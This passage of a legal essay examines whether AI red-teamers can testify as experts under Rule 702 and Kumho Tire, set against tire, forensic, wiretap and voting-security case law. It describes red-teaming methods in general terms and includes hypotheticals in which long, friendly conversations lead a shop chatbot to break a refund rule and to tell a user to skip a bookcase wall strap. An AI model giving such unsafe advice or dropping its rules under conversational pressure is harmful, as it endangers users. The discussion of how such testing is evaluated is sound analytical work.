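# AI Red-Teamers as Expert Witnesses: Judging Experience-Based Testimony under Kumho Tire

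## What AI red-teamers do and what Rule 702 requires of an expert

In AI red-teaming, people or software try to make an AI system fail or cause harm so that its makers and users learn how it fails. Some findings are easy to check, because anyone can read a transcript in which a chatbot breaks its own rules. It is harder to check a red-teamer's conclusion that a system is unusually easy to break, or that its safeguards are about as good as such safeguards get, because these judgments rest largely on the experience of attacking many other systems.

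A lawsuit could depend on such a conclusion. Someone who blames a chatbot for an injury may want a red-teamer to testify that the maker tested it carelessly, and the maker may want another to testify that the testing was careful. In US federal courts, either red-teamer's testimony would have to meet the conditions for expert testimony in Federal Rule of Evidence 702. Since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* in 1999, trial judges have had to check the reliability of testimony from experts whose knowledge comes from practice, as well as from scientists.

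### Who does the work, and with what

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red-teaming" to the US military, which by the 1960s was using a "red team" to model the Soviet Union's behaviour. Computer-security specialists adopted the term for exercises that model an adversary, and AI developers took it from them. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The definition did not specify who should do the testing, which flaws they should look for or how they should document them.

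Red teams vary a great deal in who does the work, how long they have and what access they get to the model. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues studied six exercises from public reports, most of them run by AI companies on their own models. Some teams were hand-picked specialists from inside or outside the company. They had few limits on their time (two reports describe six or seven months of work before release) and sometimes received versions of the model without its safety guardrails. Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and visitors to a live event got a single task each. Both groups reached the model only through an API, an interface for sending and receiving text. Other teams were language models that attacked language models. Computing power and the number of prompts limited these teams, and they usually needed full access to the target's internal parameters.

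Outside firms also do this work under contract. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff of such firms described red-teaming as adversarial simulation aimed at technical risks. A risk-management specialist likened it to moderating harmful content ahead of time, and would presumably run different tests.

Most AI red-teaming in the published literature is now automated. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, collected 228 published exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than five hundred words, and some never stated what would count as a harmful response. The researchers also ran 22,500 attacks with the same attacking model and method, varying only the instructions. Instructions that gave examples of harm were associated with higher success rates, and those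 that defined the harm with lower ones. The attackers were language models, so the results don't show how strongly people would respond to the same changes.

A red-team exercise produces transcripts, findings (specific failures, each reported with the conditions under which it occurred) and often a written judgment of how risky the system is. Outsiders may see little of this. Only three of the six exercises in the 2024 survey led to the publication of any specific examples of harmful output. One developer released a full dataset of 38,961 attacks. A red-teamer would bring the written judgment to court, and a dataset of attacks cannot establish that judgment on its own.

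### Where judgment enters

Suppose a furniture shop runs a customer-service chatbot with a rule never to promise a refund more than thirty days after purchase. The shop hires a red-teamer for an afternoon to test whether the chatbot follows the rule.

She has to choose what to try. She could ask the plain question in many different ways, write in another language, or keep up a long friendly conversation and bring up the refund at the end. She spends most of the afternoon on long conversations because that is where rules like this one have failed in other systems she has tested. The transcripts don't show why she made that choice. Time pressure can also affect what testers try. In one exercise that Feffer and colleagues describe in their 2024 survey, testers working under a time limit kept returning to the same area of risk because harmful outputs were easy to produce there.

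Then she has to decide when to stop. Some exercises set a fixed number of queries in advance. After sixty conversations, she has two odd replies and has found nothing new for an hour. She stops because she feels she has seen what there is to see, though a colleague might have continued until evening.

One of the odd replies reads, "We usually find a way to look after loyal customers." The shop's lawyer and a disappointed customer would probably disagree about whether that promises a refund. Researchers face the same problem on a larger scale. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that researchers often adopt their criteria for success from earlier datasets or scoring tools without stating them. It also compared eight evaluators of harmfulness on identical outputs. The choice of evaluator and cutoff could change the attack success rate (the share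 of attempted attacks scored as having made the system fail), and in one comparison it changed which model looked more robust. The experiment was small, with two models and English prompts from a single dataset, but it shows that a success rate depends partly on who or what does the scoring. Much of the field also studies risks that people may define differently, such as hate speech. In the 2024 survey, 69 of 104 research papers dealt only with such risks, and 19 dealt only with risks on which the surveyors expected agreement, such as leaks of private data.

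Last, she has to say what the result means for the shop. Two odd replies in sixty conversations do not mean that one customer in thirty will get one, since she chose conversations that were hard for the chatbot and customers don't choose theirs that way. She may well be right that the shop has a problem, but she has to rely on her experience to infer from her attacks what will happen in ordinary use. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines the same step for published success rates, including when they can be treated as measurements of a system's safety at all.

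### The four requirements

Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), a witness may qualify as an expert through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The party that offers the witness, known as the proponent, must then show the court that:

- (a) the witness's specialized knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- (b) the testimony rests on enough facts or data;
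- (c) reliable principles and methods produced it;
- (d) the opinion itself reflects a reliable use of those principles and methods on the facts of the case.

The judge needs to make these findings only when the other side objects. Qualification is the easier requirement to meet. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter in the fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, describes a dispute about residential sewage in which the trial judge found an environmental expert unqualified because his background was in industrial waste. The appeals court disagreed, finding his general experience with contaminants sufficient. A red-teamer with several years in the job would probably qualify too, at least on how systems fail. That expertise may not extend to the harm that follows. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that most red-teamers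 employed by companies have limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural, legal or ethical questions.

The phrase "principles and methods" fits a craft awkwardly. The advisory committee that drafts the federal evidence rules addressed this in its note to a 2000 amendment, using the example of an agent who interprets code words in a drug deal. The agent's principle is that people in such deals regularly use code to hide what they are doing, and the method is to apply long experience to the meaning of the conversation. A red-teamer's principle might similarly be that safeguards of a certain type tend to fail under a certain type of pressure, and the method would be to apply experience of past failures to the system in dispute.

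The committee accepted that experience alone can support expert testimony, but it required a witness who relies mainly on experience to explain how that experience leads to the conclusion and why it is a sufficient basis. In *United States v. Rodriguez* (2020), which the National Academies chapter discusses, police officers interpreted phrases from intercepted calls. They had first encountered those phrases in that investigation, and they mostly did not explain how they reached their interpretations. The appeals court held that the trial judge should not have admitted those interpretations. A red-teamer who testifies about a newly released model is in a rather similar position, since her experience comes from other systems.

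### What "reliable" means: *Daubert*, *Joiner* and *Kumho Tire*

For most of the twentieth century, courts asked whether a scientific technique had gained "general acceptance" in its field, a test named after *Frye v. United States* (1923). In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had displaced that test. The families of two children blamed birth defects on Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug, and offered eight experts who relied on animal studies, chemical comparisons and reanalysis of published data. The lower courts had excluded those experts under *Frye*. The Supreme Court told trial judges to assess reliability themselves, a duty now known as gatekeeping, and suggested several considerations, known as the Daubert factors. These are whether the technique can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed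 and published, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether it is generally accepted. The list is flexible, and no single factor is decisive.

The Bendectin experts lost anyway when the case returned to the appeals court, which complained that it had received "only the experts' qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability".

*General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997) concerned the step from data to conclusion. The plaintiff's experts said that exposure to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had promoted his lung cancer. They cited a study in which infant mice developed a different cancer, and four studies of people. Two of those four found no statistically significant link, and a third did not mention PCBs. The Supreme Court upheld the decision to exclude the experts' testimony. It found too great an "analytical gap" between the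 studies and the opinion, and held that a court need not accept an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's own say-so, or *ipse dixit*. There could be a similar gap between a red-teamer's sixty transcripts and the conclusion that "this product is unsafe for the public".

*Kumho Tire*, a case about a tire examiner, extended the judge's gatekeeping duty to all expert testimony, including testimony based on technical skill or personal experience. The judge may use whichever *Daubert* factors suit the field, but must make sure the witness applies "the same level of intellectual rigor" in court as an expert in that field does outside it.

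### Admissibility, weight and the 2023 amendment

The judge decides admissibility, which is whether the jury may hear the testimony at all. Weight is how much the jury should believe what it hears. *Daubert* made this distinction a little less clear by recommending cross-examination as the remedy for "shaky but admissible evidence". Afterwards, many judges admitted experts whose factual basis was in doubt and let the jury resolve the doubt.

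An amendment in force since December 1, 2023 was meant to stop this. It made explicit that the proponent must show the court that each requirement is more likely than not met. It also changed requirement (d), which used to concern whether the expert had applied the methods reliably. The requirement now concerns whether the opinion reflects a reliable application, so the judge should examine the conclusion itself, including any overstatement in it.

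Some objections still go to the weight of the testimony rather than its admissibility. The committee gives the example of an expert who has a sufficient basis for an opinion but has not read every existing study. The other side can raise the unread studies in cross-examination, but they are not grounds for excluding the expert. By the same reasoning, if a judge finds that sixty conversations are enough to support the red-teamer's opinion about the refund rule, her failure to try any in Spanish goes to weight. If her opinion covers every rule the chatbot has, sixty conversations may not be enough, and the judge must decide whether they are. The proponent does not have to prove that her opinion is correct, so two red-teamers with opposite conclusions can both meet the standard.

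Lawyers disagree about how many of the older, more lenient decisions are still good law. Lasker and Leader (2024), in *New Federal Rule of Evidence Rule 702*, regard many of them as overruled. Their reading is partisan, since both are practising litigators writing for defence counsel and Lasker co-wrote the article that prompted the committee's review. One of the main decisions they criticise is *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products* (2011), in which an appeals court let an expert combine several lines of evidence, none of them sufficient alone. The National Academies chapter treats the same decision as a sound account of scientific reasoning and advises only caution with pre-amendment cases. The dispute matters to red-teamers because their overall judgments often draw on many partial observations.

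*United States v. Sandoval* (2021) better supports Lasker and Leader's argument. The trial judge admitted an FBI agent's testimony about a gang based on his background, without assessing whether his method was reliable, and the appeals court approved. In its 2000 note, the committee had already rejected the idea that non-scientific experts should face less scrutiny.

All of this is federal law. Some state courts apply other tests, including general acceptance. Red-teaming testimony might be harder to admit under that test because, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, the field has no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of its work.

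Under any of these tests, a red-teamer's opinion faces three difficulties. Teams differ in what they look for and what they find. No search covers everything a system might do, and areas that are slow or difficult to attack may go entirely untested. Strategies also often go unrecorded. Some published reports mention red-teaming without describing the instructions, and Feffer and colleagues note in their 2026 review that reports of in-person exercises may omit clarifications given on the day. Memory is a poor substitute for such records, and *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), which interviewed 22 practitioners, based its questions on each person's published datasets and articles to reduce idealized recall. A witness asked two years later why she tried long conversations first may have no similar material to consult.

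## How the Supreme Court tested a tire examiner's judgment

The expert in the Supreme Court's *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Patrick Carmichael* (1999) was Dennis Carlson, a tire failure analyst who examined a blown-out tire by looking at it and feeling it. He had a master's degree in mechanical engineering, had worked at Michelin America for ten years and had testified about tires in other lawsuits. The trial judge did not doubt his qualifications but refused to let a jury hear his opinion, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision. Most of the problems with his testimony had little to do with tires, and an experienced red-teamer's testimony could have the same problems.

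### The tire and the four signs

Patrick Carmichael was driving a minivan on July 6, 1993, when its right rear tire blew out. The van overturned, killing one passenger and severely injuring others. The Carmichaels sued the tire's maker and distributor, claiming the tire was defective, and relied largely on the testimony of Carlson, a tire examiner, to prove it.

The tire was made in 1988 and was already on the van when the family bought the van used in March 1993. They then drove it about 7,000 miles. The tread, 11/32 of an inch deep when new, had worn down to 3/32 in some places and to nothing in others, and the tire had at least two badly repaired punctures. The Court treated it as undisputed that the tire blew out because the tread separated from the carcass, the layered body of the tire beneath it. It also assumed that the two should stay attached for a significant time after the tread's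 depth has worn away. The parties disputed why this tread had separated.

Carlson reasoned by elimination. If a certain kind of misuse had not caused a separation, he said, then ordinarily a defect had. The misuse he had in mind was overdeflection, which happens when a driver underinflates a tire or overloads it, and the resulting heat undoes the bond between tread and carcass. He expected an overdeflected tire to show physical signs, and he listed four:

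- more tread wear on the tire's shoulder than along its center;
- a "bead groove", where the steel loops at the tire's inner edge have pressed too hard against the wheel;
- deterioration of the sidewalls, such as discoloration;
- marks on the rim flange, the part of the wheel that extends over those loops.

If he found fewer than two of the four and had no reason to suspect a rarer cause, he concluded that the tire had a manufacturing or design defect.

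Carlson admitted that this tire showed all four signs to some degree: slightly greater wear on the shoulder, some bead groove, some discoloration and a few marks on the rim flange. He also admitted that the badly filled punctures could have produced damaging heat. But he testified that none of these signs was significant. The extra wear, for instance, was mostly on one shoulder, and he said that overdeflection would have worn both. He therefore concluded that the tire had fewer than two of the four signs, that the punctures had not caused the separation, and that a defect must have.

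Applying the two-sign test took judgment as well as counting. Four signs were visible on the tire, and Carlson's conclusion depended on his judgment that fewer than two of them qualified.

### Three courts, and whether experience is exempt

The trial judge applied the *Daubert* factors, found that all of them counted against Carlson's method, and ended the case without a trial. The plaintiffs objected that the judge had applied the factors too rigidly. On reconsideration, the judge agreed that the factors were only illustrations and conceded that people in the field might widely accept visual inspection for some purposes. The judge still excluded the testimony because Carlson's analysis of what he had seen was doubtful.

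The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed. It read *Daubert* as applying only to experts who rely on scientific principles, and it saw Carlson as relying on skill and experience. The advisory committee's 2000 note on Rule 702 quotes another appeals court's criticism of this idea, that it would be "exactly backwards" for engineers to escape screening by saying they had used no particular method.

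All nine justices of the Supreme Court rejected the exemption. Justice Breyer, who wrote the opinion, began with the text of Rule 702, which covers "scientific, technical, or other specialized knowledge" without setting a different standard for each. He then pointed out that all experts, unlike ordinary witnesses, may give opinions about things they did not observe first-hand. Judges allow this on the assumption that the opinion has a reliable basis in the expert's discipline. He also doubted that judges could separate science from technical skill, because engineering rests on science and scientists depend on engineered equipment. Red-teaming would be a good example of this difficulty, since the same person might run a scripted attack with a measurable success rate and then try another attack on a hunch.

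### Which questions a judge may ask

The *Daubert* factors apply to experience-based testimony when they are "reasonable measures" of its reliability. Whether they are depends on the issue, the expert's particular expertise and the subject of the testimony. Breyer refused to decide in advance which factors suit which professions.

Breyer noted, for example, that a lack of peer review may mean little if the expert's question is so specific that no scientist has taken an interest in it. With an engineer who relies on experience, a judge might ask how often the method has produced wrong results, or whether other engineers accept it. Breyer's example of expertise based purely on experience was a perfume tester who can tell 140 odors apart at a sniff. A judge could ask whether others in the field would accept the tester's preparation. The tester may be unable to explain how he recognizes an odor,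 but he can describe his preparation, and other testers can comment on it.

General acceptance doesn't make testimony reliable when the field itself is unreliable, and Breyer gave astrology and necromancy as examples. Likewise, showing that red-teamers share a practice doesn't prove that the practice is reliable. Even if every red-teamer inferred a product's safety from an afternoon of attacks, a judge could still ask whether such inferences tend to be right.

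An expert must bring "the same level of intellectual rigor" to court as the field brings to its ordinary work, so the judge can compare the testimony with that work. A perfume tester need not run a chemistry laboratory, but he should sniff as carefully for a lawsuit as he would for an employer. In a field whose ordinary work is careless, a witness could meet this requirement and still be unreliable. The astrology example addresses that problem, at least in principle, by letting a judge reject testimony when the field itself is unreliable.

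A judge also has wide latitude in how to investigate whether an expert's testimony is reliable. Some cases need a hearing or special written arguments, but in others the method is familiar enough that a hearing would waste time. Appeals courts must defer to both the choice of procedure and the ruling itself unless the judge abused that discretion.

### Why Carlson's opinion failed

The plaintiffs' best argument was that tire experts do inspect tires by sight and touch. The Supreme Court accepted this, and agreed that an expert may rely on long experience to draw conclusions from observations. But the trial judge had to decide whether Carlson could use visual inspection, together with his two-sign test, to find out why this particular worn and punctured tire had failed, not whether visual inspection is a good method in general.

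Several things in Carlson's own testimony suggested that he could not. He didn't know whether the tire had traveled more than 10,000 miles, or 20,000, or 50,000, yet he claimed he could judge what tiny differences in wear between its shoulder and center meant. The Court thought a judge could reasonably question a method that was precise enough to interpret those differences but too imprecise to estimate mileage. This objection is not decisive alone, since anyone can see that a shoe has worn more at the heel than at the toe without knowing how far its owner has walked. But it shows why the judge needed an independent reason to trust Carlson's finer distinctions, and Carlson did not supply one.

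When lawyers asked the tire examiner how he could tell an overdeflected tire from one that only looked overdeflected, he repeatedly referred to the "subjectiveness" of his analysis. Their question was central to the case because he had explained away every sign of overdeflection he found.

His evidence on bead grooves was weaker still. He testified that most tires have some groove and that, to know whether a suspicious one mattered, he would ideally look at many similar tires. He admitted that he had not done so.

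Carlson also formed his first conclusions from photographs, which a man named Edwards had taken, according to the Justice Department's friend-of-the-court brief, *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael*. He first inspected the tire itself on the morning of his first deposition (questioning under oath before trial), and then only for a few hours. By then he had signed a report saying that nobody had overloaded or underinflated the tire. The report based that conclusion on the normal marks on the rim flange, not on the two-sign test. It also put the remaining tread depth at 3/32 of an inch, while the other side's expert measured depths from 0.5/32 to 4/32 and apparently found greater wear along both shoulders than along the center. Nobody seems to have disputed those measurements, and they undercut Carlson's explanation that the extra wear was mainly on one side.

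The Court found no sign that other tire experts used Carlson's two-sign test or normally drew such fine distinctions about the symmetry of wear. Nobody cited an article that validated his approach, although a technical literature on tire failure existed and the Court listed some of it. Nor did anyone argue that Carlson, if he still worked at Michelin, would have told his employer on these grounds that a similar tire was defective. Without support from the *Daubert* factors or any other reasonable measure, only his own assurance connected his observations to his conclusion.

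### What the justices disagreed about

Justice Scalia, joined by Justices O'Connor and Thomas, agreed with the whole opinion but worried about how judges might use their discretion. He wrote that they may choose among reasonable ways to test an expert, but they may not abandon the task or do it badly. The *Daubert* factors are not "holy writ", but ignoring one of them may be unreasonable in a particular case, and therefore an abuse of discretion. A judge might be open to that criticism if a red-teamer claimed to be nearly always right and the judge showed no interest in how often the red-teamer had been wrong.

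Justice Stevens agreed with the general rules but declined to join the part of the opinion about Carlson. Kumho had asked the Court only whether a judge may consider the *Daubert* factors for an engineering expert. Deciding whether this judge had used them properly required studying the trial record. Stevens thought the appeals court could do that more efficiently, so he would have sent the case back. He called the majority's factual analysis well reasoned and did not argue that Carlson was reliable.

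His dissent is a reminder that the ruling was narrow. The majority held only that the trial judge had discretion to exclude Carlson. It did not hold that every judge would have had to do so, and it set no minimum number of tires examined, hours spent or articles published.

### What the committee asks of an experienced witness

The Court knew about the draft amendment to Rule 702 when it decided *Kumho Tire*, and the advisory committee later revised its note to take account of the decision. The final note, in the U.S. Code, requires a witness who relies mainly on experience to explain how that experience leads to the conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis, and also how the witness applied it reliably to the facts. A judge who does not require these explanations is "taking the expert's word for it".

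The red-teamer who spent an afternoon on the furniture shop's chatbot could meet the first demand by saying that she had seen other retail chatbots stop following their refund rules late in long, friendly conversations. To meet the second, she would have to say how many such chatbots she had tested and whether they resembled this one. For the third, she would have to identify which of her sixty conversations fit the pattern and explain why the reply about looking after loyal customers counts as a failure. A witness can do well on one demand and badly on another. Carlson, for example, may have learned a great deal in his ten years at Michelin, but he did not show that he had learned which grooves to ignore.

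The committee added that the more subjective and controversial an inquiry is, the more likely a judge should be to exclude the testimony. That standard could count against red-teamers, but the same note describes exclusion as the exception in the years after *Daubert*. It also cites with approval a case in which a handwriting examiner with long practice and extensive training testified after explaining his method in detail. The note also allows an expert to teach the jury general principles without applying them to the case. A red-teamer could explain how chatbots tend to fail and how people test them, without giving an opinion on the chatbot in dispute. Her testimony would still have to be reliable and relevant to the facts.

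The committee's further considerations, also in the U.S. Code, include whether the opinion came from work done independently of the lawsuit and whether the expert has dealt with obvious alternative explanations. An expert need not rule out every conceivable cause. In one of the committee's examples, the expert had reasonably ruled out the most obvious causes, and the court treated the remaining ones as affecting how much weight the testimony deserved.

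### An experienced investigator who could not say how often

Appeals courts have applied these demands to witnesses with considerable experience. In *United States of America versus Richard Junior Frazier*, Judge Marcus (2004) wrote for the full Eleventh Circuit in a kidnapping case. The victim testified that the defendant had also raped her, but investigators had found none of his hair or bodily fluids on her or in her car. The defense wanted Robert Tressel, a forensic investigator, to testify that "it would be expected" that some hair or fluids would have transferred, and that no forensic evidence substantiated her account.

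Tressel had been a police officer for more than a decade, had worked on between 150 and 250 sexual assault cases, and had spent thirteen years in a medical examiner's office. At a pretrial hearing, lawyers repeatedly asked him for the basis of his opinion. He named one investigation in which hair had been found, did not say how many others there were, and referred to textbooks without explaining how they supported him. He added that he didn't think anyone had ever studied how often hair transfers.

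The trial judge let Tressel describe how investigators search, which traces they most commonly find, and how thorough this search had been, but did not let him say what one would expect to find. The full appeals court agreed. Marcus observed that "expected" might mean anything from slightly more likely than not to virtually certain, so a jury could not tell what Tressel was claiming. Whichever meaning Tressel intended, he had not shown how his cases supported it.

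At trial, an FBI hair examiner described two published studies, one of which found no transfer of pubic hair to the female partners in 82.7 percent of cases. She also said she had recovered hair in only 2 to 5 percent of her own rape cases. A second FBI examiner reported finding semen in 75 to 80 percent of the sexual assault cases he had worked on. Both relied substantially on experience, but each could say how often such evidence had been found. The defense never challenged the reliability of their methods, so the decision does little to test their figures. What a failed search can show is a separate question from how often examiners find evidence.

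A divided panel of the same court had earlier overturned the conviction because it thought the trial judge had demanded scientific evidence from a witness who qualified by experience. That concern was partly justified, since Marcus did fault Tressel for lacking a "verifiable, quantitative basis". But he did so because Tressel's opinion stated a probability, and he accepted that figures from Tressel's own casework, as well as published studies, could have supported it. Marcus also acknowledged that appeals judges will sometimes uphold a ruling they would not have made themselves. *Frazier* therefore establishes that a judge may exclude such an opinion, but leaves open whether another judge might have admitted it.

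### One agent, two results

The best contrast with Tressel is Agent Broderick, a drug investigator who succeeded and failed in the same case. In *United States v. Hermanek* (2002), available on Justia, the Ninth Circuit reviewed his interpretations of wiretapped calls. He had investigated the cocaine trade for several years and interpreted hundreds of intercepted communications.

Some of his testimony concerned numbers that the speakers used as code for quantities and prices. The government explained how he decoded them and gave examples showing that his readings fit how the speakers used numbers throughout the calls. He sometimes gave the same number different meanings, which could suggest unreliability, but he explained why. The appeals court found no error in admitting this testimony and did not require him to apply a code mechanically when the speakers used it loosely.

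Broderick also interpreted words he had not encountered before this investigation, and the government offered little beyond his experience to support those interpretations. When defense lawyers questioned him, he cited his knowledge of the defendants and the seized evidence, in terms too vague to check. The judges suspected that he sometimes read a cryptic phrase as a reference to cocaine because he believed the speakers were cocaine traffickers. They called this reasoning circular and held that the trial judge should not have admitted the interpretations, but that the error was harmless because so much other evidence pointed to cocaine.

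His qualifications were the same in both parts of the case, so they cannot explain the different results. A judge could check his interpretation of the numbers against the recordings. A red-teamer risks circular reasoning if she treats an ambiguous reply as a broken rule because she has already decided that the chatbot is unsafe.

Later cases suggest that trial judges still confuse a witness's background with the reliability of the opinion. In *United States v. Enrique Valencia-Lopez* (9th Cir. 2020), an agent testified that the chance of drug cartels using coerced couriers was "almost nil, almost none". The trial judge had not found this opinion reliable, and the appeals court ordered a new trial. It also held that saying an objection goes "to the weight" does not amount to finding the testimony reliable.

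Such challenges often fail, however. The Ninth Circuit (2022) affirmed convictions in a case where three government experts had played a central role, and stressed that the trial judge had latitude in how to determine reliability. In a later case, a defendant named Benson complained that a judge had used a witness's qualifications to judge the reliability of his testimony about guns in the drug trade. The Ninth Circuit (2025) answered that the judge had made separate findings on qualifications and reliability. Both findings may have drawn on the same experience, so there can be little separation between them in practice.

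### Questions for any experienced examiner

A judge could ask a tire analyst, a police investigator or a red-teamer the following questions. Each comes from a passage in these opinions or in the committee's note.

- What exactly have you concluded about this item, and how does your method support that conclusion? The Supreme Court examined Carlson's conclusion about one tire and set aside the general merits of visual inspection.
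- Can you reliably see differences as small as the ones you rely on? Carlson drew conclusions from slight differences in wear but could not estimate the tire's mileage.
- How do you tell a real sign from something that merely looks like one? This was the question that Carlson answered by appealing to subjectiveness.
- How many similar items have you examined, and what did you find in them? Carlson had not looked at many similar tires, and Marcus noted that Tressel could point to only one investigation.
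- Did you have this rule before you reached your conclusion? Carlson's signed report gave a different reason from the one he later gave under oath.
- Would you have told an employer the same thing, on the same grounds and after the same amount of work? The Court's remark about Michelin leads to this question, as does its requirement of equal rigor in court and in ordinary practice.
- Who else works this way, and how often does the method give a wrong answer? The first half comes from the Court's search for other users of the two-sign test. The second half comes from its discussion of engineers, and the astrology example shows why a judge might need both.
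- How did you prepare for this kind of work, and would others in the field accept that preparation? This is the question for the perfume tester.
- What else could have caused what you saw, and why did you rule it out? The committee's note in the U.S. Code supplies this one, and Carlson's punctures show why it matters.
- Could someone who doubted your interpretation check it against the record? Broderick's numbers passed this test in *Hermanek*, and his new words did not.

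## Stating exactly what the red-teamer's opinion claims

*Kumho Tire* requires judges to focus on the expert's specific conclusion, so a judge has to know what a red-teamer is concluding. "This chatbot is unsafe" is too vague to assess because it could mean at least seven things, and good evidence for one may give no support to another.

### Seven conclusions from one finding

Suppose the furniture shop's chatbot is supposed to tell anyone who asks about a tall bookcase to strap it to the wall. A bookcase falls on a customer, who sues the shop and says the chatbot told him he could leave the strap off. Nobody kept a copy of his conversation.

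His lawyer hires the red-teamer. On her second afternoon, the chatbot replies, "In your case you can leave the strap off," after thirty friendly messages in which she has mentioned that her walls are solid stone and that her landlord forbids drilling. She sends the same thirty messages in ten new conversations, and the chatbot gives the bad advice in seven of them. She saves every transcript, with the date and the chatbot's version.

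In court, she might offer any of these conclusions:

1. On that date, this version of the chatbot advised a user to leave the strap off after these thirty messages.
2. Someone with a given amount of skill and time could get the same advice.
3. The chatbot is likely to give this advice to ordinary customers.
4. This version is less safe than the one it replaced.
5. The chatbot has no serious flaw of some other kind, such as revealing customers' addresses.
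6. A competent tester would have found the strap flaw before the shop released the chatbot.
7. The flaw caused the customer's injury.

Her evidence for the first conclusion is very strong. The judge can read the transcripts, and the shop's own expert can send the same messages if that version still runs, so she hardly needs her experience to defend the conclusion. The shop could ask whether she changed any settings, or argue that its rule allows an exception for stone walls, but both points are narrow and can be checked.

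### What the transcripts leave out

The second conclusion depends on who is attacking. Her success shows that a person with her skill, a couple of afternoons and an ordinary chat window can get the bad advice, but not that a beginner could do so in ten minutes. She could support that claim by asking some beginners to try. She should also say whether she means finding the thirty messages or copying them, since copying takes almost no skill once somebody has published them.

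In this lawsuit, though, nobody attacked the chatbot. The customer says he asked about a bookcase and got a bad answer, so his lawyer would much rather have the third conclusion, about ordinary use. The transcripts don't support it, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let *q* be the share of customers' conversations that resemble the red-teamer's, *f* the share of those in which the chatbot gives the bad advice, and *g* the share of all other conversations in which it does. Then:

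rate in ordinary use = *q* × *f* + (1 − *q*) × *g*

Her ten repeats give a rough estimate of *f*, about 0.7, since seven successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. The repeats don't measure *q* or *g*, so they are compatible with very different overall rates of bad advice. If *g* is zero and one conversation in a hundred resembles hers, the chatbot gives the bad advice in about 7 of every 1,000 conversations. If only one in a million resembles hers, the rate is about 7 in 10 million.

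Her experience could show how often customers get the bad advice only if it included ordinary conversations, but a red-teamer's experience consists mostly of her own attacks. The shop's records would be far better evidence. If its staff searched 200,000 customer conversations and found the bad advice in 12, they would have a rate of 6 in 100,000 without any red-teaming.

She can't say how the version she tested compares with another, because that would require using the same attacks, effort and scoring on both, and she tested only one. She also can't say that the chatbot never reveals addresses, because she spent her time on bookcases, and finding nothing is evidence only about the places she searched.

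The sixth conclusion, about what a competent tester would have found, looks closer to her expertise. But she already knew about the accident when she started, so she went straight to wall straps. A tester working before release might have had several hundred product rules to check and no reason to start with the one about wall straps. A better test would be to give several testers who had not heard of the accident the release version and the usual amount of time to test it. The conclusion would have real support if most of them found the flaw, but if one in five did, the shop could reasonably say that it had hired a competent tester and been unlucky.

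The seventh conclusion concerns causation. The customer has to prove that the chatbot gave him the bad advice, that he left the strap off because of it, and that a strap would have held the bookcase up. The red-teamer wrote her own thirty messages months later, so her transcripts aren't evidence of any of these. At most, the customer can use them to answer an objection that the chatbot could never say such a thing. A surviving copy of his conversation would settle whether he received the advice, but an engineer would still have to explain why the bookcase fell.

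### An expert who said what hackers "could" do

Long before chatbots, courts heard from experts who break into computer systems professionally. J. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, was the plaintiffs' expert in two lawsuits over Georgia's elections. The cases are useful to compare because he had not examined the State's new voting machines in the first but had tested one for weeks in the second.

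The first was *Fair Fight Action v. Raffensperger*, which voting-rights groups brought in 2018. In June 2020 the State's lawyers asked the judge to exclude J. Alex Halderman's testimony (Carr, Webb, Willard and colleagues, 2020, *Defendants' Motion to Exclude Testimony of J. Alex Halderman and Supporting Brief*). They conceded that he was an expert on voting-machine security but attacked his conclusions. What follows is their side of the argument.

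The lawyers first objected to his verbs. He wrote in his report that hackers "could infiltrate" the system and "could sabotage" or "could manipulate" parts of it, but he never said how likely any of this was. The lawyers compared him to Tressel, the investigator in *Frazier* who said that traces "would be expected".

The comparison is only partly fair. Unlike "expected", "could" means only that something is possible, and an expert can show that by doing it once, regardless of how likely anyone else is to do it. But Halderman also wrote that Georgia's system faced "a high risk of being targeted by sophisticated adversaries". The State's objection has force against that claim because it is about likelihood.

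The State also pointed out that Halderman knew of no case in which hackers had got into Georgia's voting machines or changed a vote in any US election. This is a weak reply to a claim that an attack is possible. It is more relevant to a claim that an attack is likely, though the lack of known attacks may not mean much because a deliberate attacker chooses when to act.

The lawyers' stronger objection was that he had never examined any part of the new system. They said he relied on his experience with other voting systems, the manufacturer's documents, and tests that officials in California and Pennsylvania had run. The same objection would apply to a red-teamer who gave an opinion on a chatbot she had never used.

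The State also objected that most of Halderman's report discussed Georgia's new voting machines, while the plaintiffs were challenging the old ones. If that description of the lawsuit was right, his opinion could have been entirely correct and still useless. The red-teamer's opinion in the bookcase case could have the same problem if the red-teamer tested the September version of the chatbot and the customer had used the one from March.

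The State also argued that Halderman favored hand-marked paper ballots and had reasoned backward from that preference. Asked at his deposition whether he would ever support electronic machines over paper, leaving aside voters with disabilities, he answered, "In general, no." A policy preference doesn't make an expert's technical findings wrong, but he should keep the two separate, because a red-teamer who thinks no chatbot should ever give safety advice would condemn this one without testing it. The lawyers also quoted a Pennsylvania federal court that had recently found Halderman more of an advocate than an expert, though that court was assessing his testimony in a different case.

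The State won the lawsuit, apparently for reasons unrelated to Halderman. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Fair Fight Action v. Raffensperger* describes a 2022 trial without a jury, with more than fifty witnesses, and a judgment for the defendants that September. The holdings it lists concern training on canceled absentee ballots, managing voter rolls and matching registration details. None is about whether anyone could hack a voting machine, so the judgment does not show that the State's criticisms of him were right.

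### The same expert after weeks with the machine

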